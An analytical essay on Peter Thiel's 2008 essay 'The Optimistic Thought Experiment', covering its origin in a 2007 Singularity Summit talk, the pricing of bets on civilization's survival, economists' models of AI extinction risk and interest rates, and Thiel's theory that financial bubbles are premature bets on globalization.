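# Peter Thiel's 2008 essay "The Optimistic Thought Experiment"

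## The essay, its question and the singularity talk that came before it

"The Optimistic Thought Experiment" is an essay by the American investor Peter Thiel about how to invest when civilization may collapse. It appeared in early 2008 in *Policy Review*, the journal of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Thiel argues that nobody can profit from a collapse, so investors should work out what the world must look like if none comes, and invest on that basis. He equates that world with successful globalization, and he interprets three centuries of financial bubbles as premature bets on it. He first presented much of this reasoning in September 2007, in a talk at a conference on artificial intelligence.

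Thiel was forty when the essay came out. He had studied philosophy and law at Stanford, worked briefly at a New York law firm and traded derivatives for Credit Suisse. He told Ronald Bailey in an interview for Reason, *Technology Is at the Center*, that he invested in the online payments company PayPal in late 1998, joined as interim chief executive and saw it grow from four people to 900. By 2008 eBay owned PayPal, and Thiel ran Clarium Capital, a global macro hedge fund, meaning that it bet on large economic and political trends across countries and markets. He had also launched Founders Fund, an early-stage venture capital group according to Stanford Law School's *On Innovation, Entrepreneurialism, and Law*. He was Facebook's first outside investor, and his stake cost him $500,000 according to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity*. He also advised the Singularity Institute for Artificial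 Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose chief goal was to make sure that any machine smarter than humans would be friendly to them.

The Hoover Institution (2008) text has thirty notes and the subtitle "In the Long Run, There are No Good Bets Against Globalization". Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization* places it in the February/March issue. Each of its four parts begins with verses from the Bible. The untitled opening uses Luke on the days of Noah, when people ate, drank and married until the flood came. The second part, a history of bubbles, begins with the Tower of Babel. This is an odd choice for an essay in which Thiel advises investors to bet on the unification of the world, since in Genesis God stops the project. The third and longest part covers the boom of Thiel's own day and its three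 current forms (China, technology and hedge funds), and begins with the list of luxury cargo from the fall of Babylon in Revelation. The short last part, "The other way", begins with the new heaven and the new earth.

The blog post *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment* (2008) put the essay's length at 10,000 words. Its writer had read the essay twice and still did not fully understand the link between bubbles and globalization.

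### Calm markets, frightened scientists

Thiel starts with two older attitudes to the end of the world. In what he calls the Judeo-Western tradition, the catastrophe expected at the end of history made earthly wealth a poor goal in life. The rationalists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries left talk of the apocalypse to the stupid, the wicked and the insane. But the prospect of catastrophe returned from 1914, and faster after 1945, this time with scientists and technologists predicting it. His list for 2008 includes runaway global warming, "murderous robots", Ebola viruses recombined with smallpox, nanotechnology that dissolves the living world into gray goo, and miniature nuclear bombs in briefcases.

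Thiel's most obvious case is the spread of ordinary nuclear weapons. One country had them in 1945, and five declared powers had them at the height of the Cold War. By 2008 Thiel counted two more known nuclear states and perhaps others, and he asked what would happen with 20 nuclear states in 2020 or 50 in 2050. He says that no stable equilibrium exists past some number of nuclear states, but he doesn't estimate that number.

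Share prices did not reflect this fear. Thiel borrows from the historian Niall Ferguson the "paradox of the newspaper", in which sickening news pages sit next to optimistic business pages, and gives two explanations. One is that people who bet on financial doom had been wrong for so long that they had lost most of their money and could no longer influence prices, as could happen to any group of traders who kept losing.

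The other explanation is that even an investor with perfect foresight could not profit from predicting the end of the world. Someone who hoards gold coins will have nobody to trade with if the world ends, and will have missed the market's gains if it doesn't. A mutual fund manager likewise gets no benefit from thinking about thermonuclear war, because no mutual funds would survive it. On this account, a calm market is poor evidence that the world is safe, because traders who think nuclear war is likely but see no way to collect on the bet may behave much like traders who think it is impossible.

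### The question turned round

Thiel thinks it would be "an abdication" for macro investors like himself not to ask how the risk of a comprehensive collapse should affect their decisions. He defines a "secular apocalypse" from the investor's point of view, as a world where capitalism fails. The definition covers human extinction, most likely through a runaway technological disaster, and a series of wars and crises bad enough to drive the developed world to fascism or anarchy.

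This definition judges the end of the world by what happens to investments. It treats anarchy and extinction alike because a portfolio would be worth the same in both, even though billions of people might live through the anarchy. Taken literally, it also covers a happy future that has stopped using markets, though every example Thiel gives is grim.

Asking Thiel's question directly leads to "paradoxes, absurdities, or at best money-losing investment schemes". He therefore supposes that no secular apocalypse happens, and asks what must be true of that world and which investments would do surprisingly well in it. This is the optimistic thought experiment. Thiel keeps "optimistic" in quotation marks, which is apt because he is setting aside the futures in which no prediction could make money, not predicting that things will go well.

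Thiel's investor and the fund manager who never thinks about war both invest as though the world will survive, but they expect different worlds. The manager expects the future to resemble the present. Thiel's investor believes in the danger but assumes survival, and so has to ask what averted the disaster. Whatever did so is probably large, strange and cheap today. Thiel compares this to a forest, where an observer who never thinks about fire will undervalue the trees that can withstand one.

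Thiel applies the method later in the essay. If humanity gets through the century without destroying itself, he reasons, there should be a valuable industry that protects people against destructive technologies. He calls it New Defense, finds no sign of it in 2008, and blames the "complacent myopia" of Silicon Valley's venture capitalists. The example also shows where the method is loose, because humanity might survive through deterrence, treaties or luck, which investors can't buy shares in.

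Thiel's general answer to what must be true of the surviving world is globalization, by which he means the breaking down of barriers between nations, leading to a world market and more power for transnational elites and organizations. An apocalypse would be worldwide, so he looks for its alternative in worldwide events. Some versions of globalization end in global anarchy and others in global tyranny. "Good globalization", his term for a peaceful and free integration of the world, has to avoid both. In a note, he writes that betting on globalization is only the necessary condition of the experiment. The sufficient condition would be to identify which globalization could save the world, and he says he addresses that only in occasional remarks, "between the lines, as it were".

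Thiel also warns that thought experiments are "notoriously misleading" because they cannot be falsified empirically, and he quotes Milton on the mind that can make a heaven of hell, a line spoken by Satan in *Paradise Lost*. In a later note to an arithmetical example about a share worth $10 or $100, he extends the point to probabilities, arguing that nobody can directly measure the chance that globalization succeeds, because the world has only one history. The warning is fair, but it does not cover the essay's claims about what investors believed in 1720 or 1999, since historical evidence can count against those.

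### "Financial markets and the Singularity"

Thiel had already defended this kind of reasoning in public. The singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and the rapid change that people expect to follow. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the word from physics, where the standard models break down at the center of a black hole. In a September 2007 interview that Reason later printed, Bailey asked Thiel whether he was betting on a singularity. Thiel replied that such events happen only once, so nobody can test them by experiment or give their odds. But he thought falsifiability was "a bit too strong a criterion". He said that nobody could have given the odds of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, yet people would have done well to worry about one.

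The two men were talking between sessions of the second Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Thiel had founded the year before. It took place on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, and its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson (2007), announced Thiel as both master of ceremonies and a speaker with new ideas about finance. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) put the audience at about 600. According to the notes in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), Thiel said in his welcome that the new century would be far greater or far more terrible than the last. Nearly the same sentence appears in the closing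 part of the essay.

His own talk appears in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the organizer's list of recordings, as "Financial markets and the Singularity". It begins with a claim about the probability of the world's possible futures, which can be drawn as a bell curve with ordinary outcomes in the middle and extreme ones in the tails. Thiel said that both tails are much fatter than people think, meaning that very good and very bad futures are likelier and more extreme than people expect.

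Next he asked what an investor can do about each tail. A successful singularity would bring the biggest boom in history, while a failed one would blow up the world and leave nothing to invest in. Axios quotes his remark that a person who predicts the end of the world, even correctly, will "still not make a lot of money". An investor can therefore bet only on the good tail. There, he expected one company or team to take over the world and be worth more than everything else put together. An investor would have to own that winner, or some proxy for it.

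Thiel then argued that if investors partly foresee a future of this kind, markets should go through manias and busts of unprecedented size, and he thought the previous 25 or 30 years had looked just like that. He saw prices swinging more widely, although under standard theory more information should make them smoother. He interpreted the booms as bets on the singularity or on proxies for it, such as globalization. His examples were outer space in the late 1960s, when people thought that whoever controlled space would drive the change, then Japan, the internet and, by 2007, emerging markets and Wall Street's financial engineering. He even suggested that investors saw most clearly in March 2000, at the top of the internet boom, when they recognized that the old economy was doomed in the long run and paid any price for what looked like the only way out.

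If all this is right, the series of booms can end only when one of them turns out to be real or the world ends. Thiel did not claim to know which boom would be real. He advised the audience to look for emerging booms that nobody had yet noticed, and guessed that the next one would be none of those he had listed.

The argument is weak where it moves from theory to markets, because one would expect wild prices from cheap credit as well as from investors groping towards a singularity. Thiel himself gives that rival explanation in a note to the essay, which says central banks' panicked, coordinated rate cuts after the Russian default of 1998 set off the last stage of the technology bubble. The premise of accelerating change also had critics at the Summit. According to Bailey's report, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent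 a year over the past century, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil answered that such figures don't capture how much better products have become. *Singularity summit* (2007), a blog post, called Thiel's talk "goofy" but praised the comments near the end on the positions of the investor Warren Buffett, who also appears in the essay as an insurer of catastrophes.

### Globalization in the singularity's place

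The essay, published five months after the talk, repeats much of it, including the fat tails (now "radically divergent alternatives"), the complaint that markets had become more volatile when they should have become less so, and the peak of clarity in March 2000. The terms "singularity" and "artificial intelligence" don't appear in the Hoover Institution text. The essay still mentions murderous robots, gray goo and runaway technological disaster, but only as dangers. Good globalization replaces the talk's good singularity.

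The shift from the singularity to globalization is clearest in Thiel's treatment of the space boom. In the talk, he describes investors of the 1960s as betting on the singularity, but in a note to the essay he describes them as betting on globalization. If globalization means the removal of all barriers, he writes, its most literal form is the conquest of outer space. In note 18, he calls technology the "one other domain" whose possible futures diverge as widely as those of globalization, and adds that technologies which involve globalization, such as the internet, almost necessarily produce great miscalculations. Technology thus has a smaller role in the essay's theory. It was the source of both tails in the talk, whereas in the essay the spread of destructive technology narrows the path to a political and commercial order.

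The essay suggests investing in whatever gains most from an integrated world, rather than in a single winner, as the earlier singularity talk suggested. Thiel looks for such investments in Chinese labor, internet companies and global finance, but cautions at length about each.

It also changes the evidence, because nobody has seen a singularity, whereas globalization has a record. Thiel can cite trade as a share of output, or the number of people living outside their country of birth, to say that the world had returned to its 1913 level of globalization. But the record also weakens the comparison with the singularity. A singularity that destroys the world is the end by definition, whereas globalization failed after 1914 and, by Thiel's own dating, did not reach its low point until 1949, and stock markets survived, as did capitalism in much of the world.

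To present only two outcomes, as he did in the talk, Thiel therefore has to assume that globalization can now end only in a world war, and that modern weapons would make such a war apocalyptic. The talk did not need this premise. He writes, "The real alternative to good globalization is world war", and says investors "have no choice" but to bet on globalization. Yet in the last pages he predicts that globalization will wane in the near future as the bubbles burst, and he tells readers not to confuse such a backlash with the end of the world. A long, partial retreat in which markets stay open and there is no world war is a third outcome, and the thought experiment doesn't cover how investors should act in that case.

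## How to price an investment that pays only if civilization survives

In the Hoover Institution text, Thiel writes of investors who bet on doom, "Heads or tails, they lose." An investor can collect a profit only if the world survives. Thiel uses a short calculation to ask how much such an investor should be willing to pay.

### The $10 share

Thiel imagines a business whose shares will be worth $100 each if globalization succeeds, which he supposes has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The other case is "too terrible to consider", so the share counts for nothing there. The share's expected value, its average value across all futures weighted by their probability, is $10. But in every world where investors survive, it is worth $100. Thiel asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, "and indeed any price up to $100". He doesn't quite answer, saying only that a "perceived lack of alternatives"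 may push prices to greater extremes than in ordinary times.

The right price depends on what else the buyer could do with the money. Suppose a share costs $50 and will be worth $100 if civilization survives and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of survival is one in ten, the expected loss is 80 percent, which is terrible by ordinary standards. But the share is still a better choice than leaving the $50 in a bank account that pays no interest. If civilization survives, the buyer has $100 instead of $50, and if it doesn't, both the share and the account are worthless. By the same reasoning, the share is better than the account at any price below $100.

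An investor could instead spend the money today, on dinners for example, and enjoy them whether or not a catastrophe follows. A buyer who is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about the average payoff, and who doesn't mind waiting would give up at most $10 worth of dinners for a 1 in 10 chance of $100. Most people would probably give up less, since an extra $100 matters less in a rich and peaceful future.

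A short formula shows why the two comparisons differ. Let p be the probability that civilization survives, and let A and B be the values that investors put on two assets if it does. If both assets pay on the same date and are worthless otherwise, then:

price of A / price of B = (p × A) / (p × B) = A / B

The p cancels when we divide the price of one such asset by the price of another. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives the general version of this result from the stochastic discount factor, which is the weight that investors put today on a dollar in each possible future. That weight is zero after human extinction, because nobody is left to want the dollar, so the ratio of the two prices depends only on the other futures. An investor can therefore ignore the chance of doom when choosing between two such assets, but not when choosing between saving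 and spending, because p reduces the value of money saved but not of money spent now.

This is also a problem for the $100 price. The bank account in the comparison is itself a bad deal, since it has a 9 in 10 chance of ending up worthless. People who saw this would rather spend their money, so banks would have to offer more interest to attract deposits. Risk-neutral savers would demand a tenfold return, so $10 in the bank would grow to $100 if civilization survived. Nobody would then pay more than $10 for a share that does the same. Once interest rates reflect the danger, both ways of pricing the share give $10. The price can stay near $100 only if savers ignore the danger or have no choice but to save. Pension funds and mutual funds have no choice, since they can't spend their clients' money instead of investing it.

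Thiel also suggests that extreme valuations may be "an indirect measure of the narrowness of the path set before us". This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the probability of survival cancels out when comparing investments that pay only if civilization survives. If internet shares are expensive compared with old industrial ones, investors may expect the internet to matter more in the world that survives, but the comparison doesn't show how likely survival is.

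Thiel extends the reasoning to individuals who face a "personal apocalypse", such as the tens of millions of Americans approaching retirement without enough money, for whom the housing boom looked like a last chance to build wealth. Their desperation is similar, but the calculation is different because a retiree who loses the bet on housing lives on with less money than before.

### Selling insurance against catastrophe

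Thiel's "reverse version" of the share is selling insurance against global catastrophe. Unlike the buyer of the share, who pays now and collects if the world survives, the insurer collects a premium now and pays out only if disaster strikes and someone is left to make a claim. At the odds in Thiel's example, the fair premium for $100 of cover against collapse would be $90. But an insurer who knows that a real collapse would wipe out the claims could profit from any premium above zero.

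In note 26, Thiel goes through four outcomes for an insurer. In a year without a major catastrophe, the insurer keeps the whole premium. After a major one such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, higher premiums in later years more than make up for the losses, and Thiel points out that insurance shares rose afterward. After something larger, such as a surprise nuclear bomb, the losses are significant, but a government bailout or canceled policies would probably reduce them. In the last outcome, no functioning market or government remains, and Thiel puts the insurer's "losses" in quotation marks because there may be nobody left to collect payment.

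Thiel's real-world example is Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. He writes that Buffett had moved the company from "value" investments, often businesses with stable cash flows, into global insurance and reinsurance (the insurance of insurers). Thiel calls these industries perhaps one of the purest bets on the optimistic thought experiment, but he gives no evidence that Buffett saw them that way. Insurance also appeals to investors for a more ordinary reason, since premiums arrive long before most claims and can earn money in the meantime.

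Insurance against the end of the world is worth nothing to its holder because it could never pay out, so people who buy catastrophe cover must have smaller disasters in mind. Those disasters can ruin an insurer while the world goes on, which makes the third outcome more dangerous than Thiel allows. Later in 2008 the American government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against defaults on debt. The rescue saved the company's customers, but its shareholders lost almost everything.

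### Trees that survive the fire

The examples of the share and the policy show how survival affects prices, but not which assets to buy. Thiel's comparison with trees that withstand a forest fire gives a rule for choosing them. An investor lists the disasters a surviving world would have had to get through, works out what must have existed for it to survive them, and buys those assets while other people still price them as if no disaster were coming.

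Suppose a vaccine technology would be worth $100 million in a world that stopped a dangerous pandemic and $5 million in a world that never had one. An investor who thinks such pandemics are next to impossible will pay about $5 million. A second investor thinks there is an even chance of a pandemic, and that half of such pandemics would end civilization. Both investors ignore futures in which civilization collapses, which for the second investor are a quarter of the total. People stop a pandemic in one third of the second investor's remaining futures, which brings the technology's average value across the remaining futures to about $37 million. The valuations differ because the investors disagree about how likely a surviving civilization is to have faced a pandemic.

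This is the most useful part of the argument. It requires only a fair chance of disasters that the right asset could contain, not a high chance of total collapse. It also requires that the asset's owners get paid. A government might cap the price of a vaccine or override its patents in an emergency, and then the vaccine could save the world without enriching its owners.

Assuming that civilization survives also isn't enough to justify choosing an insurer over a vaccine maker. Both are bets on survival, but the insurer does best if nothing happens, while the vaccine maker does best if something terrible happens and people contain it. In the third of Thiel's four outcomes, the insurer could lose heavily while the vaccine maker made a fortune.

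### Disasters that leave something standing

The p in the formula cancels only if the catastrophe destroys every asset alike, and most catastrophes don't. A reader of *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson's summary of the essay on AVC, objected that investors in the early Cold War could ignore nuclear war because everyone would die together. The reader thought prices now also had to reflect a "mini-apocalypse", an event like September 11 or bigger, after which life goes on but is more fearful and less productive.

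The objection applies even to Thiel's secular apocalypse, because people who live through anarchy still need to eat. Farmland, tools and stored food would be very valuable to them, so even a small chance of anarchy is a reason to own some. Thiel could reply that he is writing for investors in securities, and that a share in a farming company is worthless without courts and markets. His argument would then hold for fund managers, but not for people who can buy farmland directly.

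*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a partial catastrophe. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents produced most of the paper from it. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25 percent worse off. Shares in AI companies gain from the same event, so households buy them as partial insurance. With a 1 percent chance of the event in each period, AI shares have roughly twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares. Adding a risk of extinction narrows the gap, because households can't benefit from a hedge if they don't survive. This is close to Thiel's reasoning, except that the premium comes from a disaster that investors survive.

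A second difficulty is that the gap between Thiel's two prices depends on how likely collapse is. If the chance of survival is 1 in 10, the expected value is $10 and the ceiling is $100. If the chance is 98 percent, the expected value is $98, so even an investor who ignored the risk would overpay by at most $2. A 2 percent risk of collapse would be frightening and a good reason to spend public money on prevention, but it wouldn't explain a bubble.

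Fund managers' pay may explain high prices without any threat of apocalypse. Another of Wilson's readers, who had worked in finance, pointed out that managers earn big money when they win and only slightly less when they lose. They would therefore bet heavily whether or not the world was in danger. Both forces may operate at once, but the two explanations differ on losses that clients live through. Lopsided pay encourages managers to ignore those losses too, whereas Thiel's argument gives them a reason to ignore only the losses that nobody survives. Overpriced mortgage debt is therefore better evidence for the pay explanation.

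### The peso problem and rare disasters

The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the essay in an April 2008 Marginal Revolution post, *Peter Thiel on the Great Bubble*. He took it to mean that catastrophic risk had never been higher and that "the peso problem", which he explained as "changing small probabilities of total collapse", was distorting asset prices more than ever before. The term comes from Mexico in the early 1970s, when peso deposits earned more interest than dollar deposits even though the exchange rate was fixed. The gap looked like a mistake until Mexico devalued the peso in 1976.

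A peso problem arises when investors allow for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. In Thiel's example, they would do this by paying $10 a share. Survivors would see a tenfold gain, and a historian among them might conclude that the share had been absurdly cheap. At a price near $100, there would be no unusual gain. Cowen's remark about changing probabilities also fits only the $10 price, which would double if the chance of success rose from 10 to 20 percent. The $100 ceiling would not change.

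Small probabilities of total collapse shouldn't move prices much on their own, however, because a rise in the risk from 1 to 2 percent only lowers the expected value of a $100 payoff from $99 to $98. In economists' models, rare disasters that fall short of total collapse have larger effects. Thomas Rietz in 1988 and Robert Barro in 2006 used such disasters to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. In a depression or a war, people are poor and badly need whatever their assets still pay. Investors therefore pay less beforehand for shares that would crash at such a time, and more for bonds that would hold their value.

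Andrews and Farboodi distinguish extinction from a disaster in which safe assets still pay. The risk of such a disaster can lower interest rates because people save to prepare for it, while the risk of extinction should raise them.

### Interest rates and the danger from AI

Several economists have tried to use that difference to find out whether investors expect AI to transform or destroy the world. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that pushes world economic growth above 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction. People who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, so either belief should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction risk lowers them while growth raises both future profits and the rate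 at which investors discount those profits.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, give a formula for bond yields that includes the chance of survival. In simplified form:

1 + yearly interest rate = 1 / (s × v)

Here s is the chance of surviving a year, and v is what a dollar next year is worth today to someone certain to survive until then. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. Thiel gives no date for his 9 in 10 chance of failure, but if failure meant extinction and the risk were spread evenly over 30 years, it would add about eight points. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms.

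Taken at face value, that means investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon. Rates were lower when the argument first appeared as a blog post in January 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish said those rates could mean either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong.

The mechanism also allows an exception to "heads or tails, they lose", because a person who expects the end can borrow for 30 years, spend the money and never repay it. The borrower gains by consuming more before the end. This is hard to do on a large scale, since lenders want collateral, and a borrower who turns out to be wrong must repay with interest. Many people would also rather plan for the futures in which their plans still matter. If most savers behave like that, interest rates will understate the danger, and Thiel's higher prices become more plausible.

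Other replies concern growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new kinds of goods, for instance, people who are already rich may still want more money, and they may go on saving.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which transformative AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete to build wealth before the AI arrives, because wealth will determine who controls the automated labor. One-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near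 zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. One therefore can't infer what investors believe from a low rate without knowing which model is right.

Looking at changes in rates avoids some of this. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the simplest model, each release would have reduced the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered expected growth, or both. The extreme outcome could be extinction or limitless plenty, since asset holdings stop mattering in either. They find the implied changes surprisingly large and consider other causes, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save more.

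Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found a similar pattern in estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the four they tested fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total around AI news. So AI releases don't seem to have pushed rates up by making investors more afraid of extinction.

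A fading fear of extinction also cannot fully explain why yields fell around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using the cancellation described earlier, comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction alone would not change the ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change at maturities of nine years and more.

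## Globalization as an explanation of financial bubbles

The pricing argument is a reason for investors to bet on survival, but it doesn't describe the world that survives. Thiel thinks that world will be globally integrated. He also thinks that investors have been betting on it for three hundred years, usually too early, and that most financial bubbles come from these premature bets.

### Why Thiel sees no good bet against globalization

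Thiel considers how globalization could end. Individuals and small communities could opt out, but he doubts that everyone in every country would freely give up its benefits. Even North Korea exports heroin and ballistic missiles so that its rulers can import cognac and German cars. Opponents could not stop globalization together either, because a worldwide program against worldwide integration contradicts itself. He expects any global gathering of them to fall apart or become a cover for a bad kind of globalization, such as a world communist revolution. The remaining possibility is accident or miscalculation, by which he means world war, and nobody could collect on a bet that one would happen.

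Integration is also dangerous because it helps terrorists, weapons and laundered money cross borders, and makes groups that once lived peacefully apart feel threatened. Thiel calls the path between anarchy and tyranny "straight and narrow" because destructive technology spreads and human nature is hard to improve.

Thiel's list of endings leaves out a partial retreat, in which each government raises barriers for its own reasons. Yet he gives an example of one, the Smoot-Hawley tariff that Congress enacted in 1930. He calls it a declaration of global trade war and says the collapse of the globalizing economies began in earnest with it, nine years before the Second World War.

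The other weakness is that Thiel leaves "good" globalization largely undefined, as he admits in note 6. In 2008, an investor in a Chinese state bank and an investor in an American internet company could both have claimed to be following his advice. And if good globalization means whatever avoids catastrophe, then investors need it by definition, but we learn nothing about trade from that.

In a close reading on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger jacksonw also objects that Thiel uses "globalization" for anything that ties the fates of distant places together, including both missiles and commerce. Jacksonw argues that less trade would do little to reduce the danger from pandemics, AI or nuclear weapons.

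### Paris and London in 1720, Tokyo in 1989

Thiel writes that almost every bubble has involved "a serious miscalculation about the true probability of successful globalization". He reasons that large errors require great uncertainty, and that the greatest uncertainties have been about how fast and in what form the world will unite. Investors place their hopes in whatever would gain most from unification, and prices collapse when the obstacles become obvious.

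The first of Thiel's two cases from 1720 is the Mississippi Company. The French crown was nearly bankrupt, and the financier John Law planned to turn its debts into shares in a company that would trade with Louisiana. Law also issued paper money backed by the future proceeds. In 1719 the company's monopoly grew to include the East Indies, China and the South Seas, and at its peak the company was worth nearly as much as France. Louisiana then had a few thousand French settlers, many of them criminals. When confidence slipped, the company paraded laborers through Paris with shovels and pickaxes, as if to mine gold. The shares plunged again once Parisians heard that almost none of the laborers had boarded a ship. Thiel notes that by 2007 the Louisiana Territory was worth more than France, though Law's investors got almost none of that value.

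In London, the South Sea Company promised trade with Spanish America. According to Thiel, its shares began to fall when Philip V of Spain refused, in a letter, to open his ports in Chile and Peru. The British market did not regain its 1720 level until 1815, the year of Waterloo.

Thiel's account of London leaves out much of what drove prices. Britain and Spain had gone to war in 1718, so the South Sea Company's American trade had already stopped when the boom began. Its shares rose sharply in early 1720 as Parliament approved a plan for the company to take over much of the national debt by giving the debt's holders shares in exchange. The company also lent people money to buy more shares. In Paris, John Law's bank printed notes and lent them to buyers of Mississippi Company shares. The prospect of distant trade attracted investors to both companies, but they bought many of their shares with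 borrowed money.

Japan is a harder case for the theory, since Thiel calls it the most insular of developed countries. He says the bubble of the late 1980s took off when people began to believe that "Japan Inc." might run the planet. Management textbooks treated the Japanese company as the final form of industrial harmony. By 1989 Japanese shares made up almost half the value of the world's stock markets, and the land under the emperor's palace in Tokyo was supposedly worth more than California. But the Bank of Japan had halved its discount rate between January 1986 and February 1987, and banks lent freely against land. Thiel also makes a weaker claim about Japan than his general rule, saying only that the bubble would have been "far more restrained" without the globalization story. This means the story made the bubble bigger, but something else may have started it.

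### The Great Boom and the "peak of clarity"

Thiel counts more booms in the 25 years before 2008 than in all earlier history. He was most puzzled that Americans went from an internet bubble to a housing bubble within five years, since people don't normally make the same mistake twice so quickly. He concludes that these were parts of one Great Boom, in which investors kept moving the same hope from market to market. *Macro Man* (Gopinath 2007), a Bloomberg Markets cover story, reports that Thiel already thought in 2002 that the internet bubble had never really popped and had turned into a housing frenzy. He opened Clarium weeks after selling PayPal, to beat the bubble a second time.

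Thiel says the Great Boom as a whole is either not a bubble or "the final and greatest bubble in history". The high prices will prove justified if globalization succeeds, but if it fails, the resulting war will leave no markets in which another bubble could form. This argument depends on his premise that there is "not much time left", which he doesn't support with a date or an estimate.

Thiel uses the same reasoning to suggest that March 2000 was a peak of clarity. Nasdaq companies were then worth $6.6 trillion and those on the New York Stock Exchange $10.2 trillion. Employees were leaving stable jobs for internet companies that might fail, and Thiel thinks they did so because they saw no future anywhere else. But they would have done the same if they had been greedy or dazzled. jacksonw likes Thiel's idea but calls it "very subjective and fuzzy".

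The investors of 2000 were right that internet companies would come to dominate the stock market. But Google had not yet gone public, and the Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value by late 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Thiel's conduct in 2000 was more cautious than his later theory. *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) quotes David Sacks, PayPal's former chief operating officer, on the company's $100 million funding round that March. By his account, most people at the company wanted to hold out for better terms, but Thiel pushed to close the deal, and the market crashed a couple of days later.

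### China and "China", technology and "technology"

Thiel also writes that all of today's bubbles will burst "in every possible future", which seems to contradict the idea that the Great Boom may not be a bubble. He reconciles the two by distinguishing China, the real economy, from "China", the shares that foreigners can buy. The economy could flourish while the shares did badly, because insiders keep the best businesses and know when to sell the rest. He adds that the Shanghai market partly depended on a lack of globalization. Chinese savers could not easily move money abroad, and inflation was eroding their bank deposits, so they bought shares at home. Buying "China" was therefore partly a bet that the barriers to moving money abroad would stay.

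In technology, Thiel distinguishes companies that solve hard engineering problems from those that are technology companies in name only, such as a pet food seller with a website and Super Bowl advertisements. He also puts large firms such as Microsoft, Dell and Cisco in the second group, because big innovations would threaten them, and contrasts them with Google and Intel. He draws a similar distinction between true hedge funds, which move capital to better uses, and "hedge funds" that copy trading strategies until they stop working. Some of those trades could make good globalization less likely. For example, funds that overpay for shares in badly governed countries reward bad government.

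These distinctions are sensible, but they make the theory easy to protect. Whenever an investment in globalization fails, Thiel can say that it wasn't real globalization. The theory has to be judged by what he named beforehand, and his technology list has held up poorly. Microsoft became one of the world's most valuable companies, while Intel missed the smartphone market and fell far behind Nvidia in AI chips.

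In an interview for *The Facebook Effect* (Kirkpatrick, 2010), Thiel said of investments geared towards good globalization, "Facebook is perhaps the purest expression of that I can ..." About three quarters of its active users then lived outside the United States. Facebook was a superb investment, and Parloff reports that Thiel's $500,000 had brought him more than $1 billion in cash by 2014. It is weaker evidence for his theory, because China had blocked the site in 2009. Facebook therefore made its fortune in a world that was only partly integrated, without access to the largest national population of internet users.

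### Bubbles that do not fit

Thiel says it would be hard to start a mania over "a utility company or a regional business in secular decline", because the range of possible outcomes is too narrow. He is wrong about utilities. American investors in the 1920s speculated wildly in companies that owned electric utilities, including Samuel Insull's, which collapsed in 1932. GameStop, a chain of video game shops that was losing customers to downloads, comes close to his second example, and its share price rose about twentyfold in January 2021.

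The housing boom only partly fits Thiel's thesis. Theopolis Institute's *Global Boom and Bust* (2018) finds that the thesis "works neatly" there, since Thiel says the greatest booms were in London, Manhattan, Shanghai and Dubai, the cities that would run a united world. In the United States, however, the worst crashes came elsewhere. House prices fell by about a quarter in and around New York but by roughly 60 percent in Las Vegas, where few people bought suburban houses as an investment in the world economy.

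Cheap credit explains Las Vegas better than globalization does. A reader of AVC objected that bubbles almost always involve cheap money, which makes it possible to sell the "illusory dream". Thiel concedes something similar about the internet bubble in his note on the central banks' rate cuts of 1998. Both explanations can be true, since credit can supply the money while globalization is one of several stories people use to decide where to invest it. Credit also explains how people without savings could bid up prices, which globalization can't. But credit alone doesn't explain why the money went to radio shares in one decade and Tokyo land in another.

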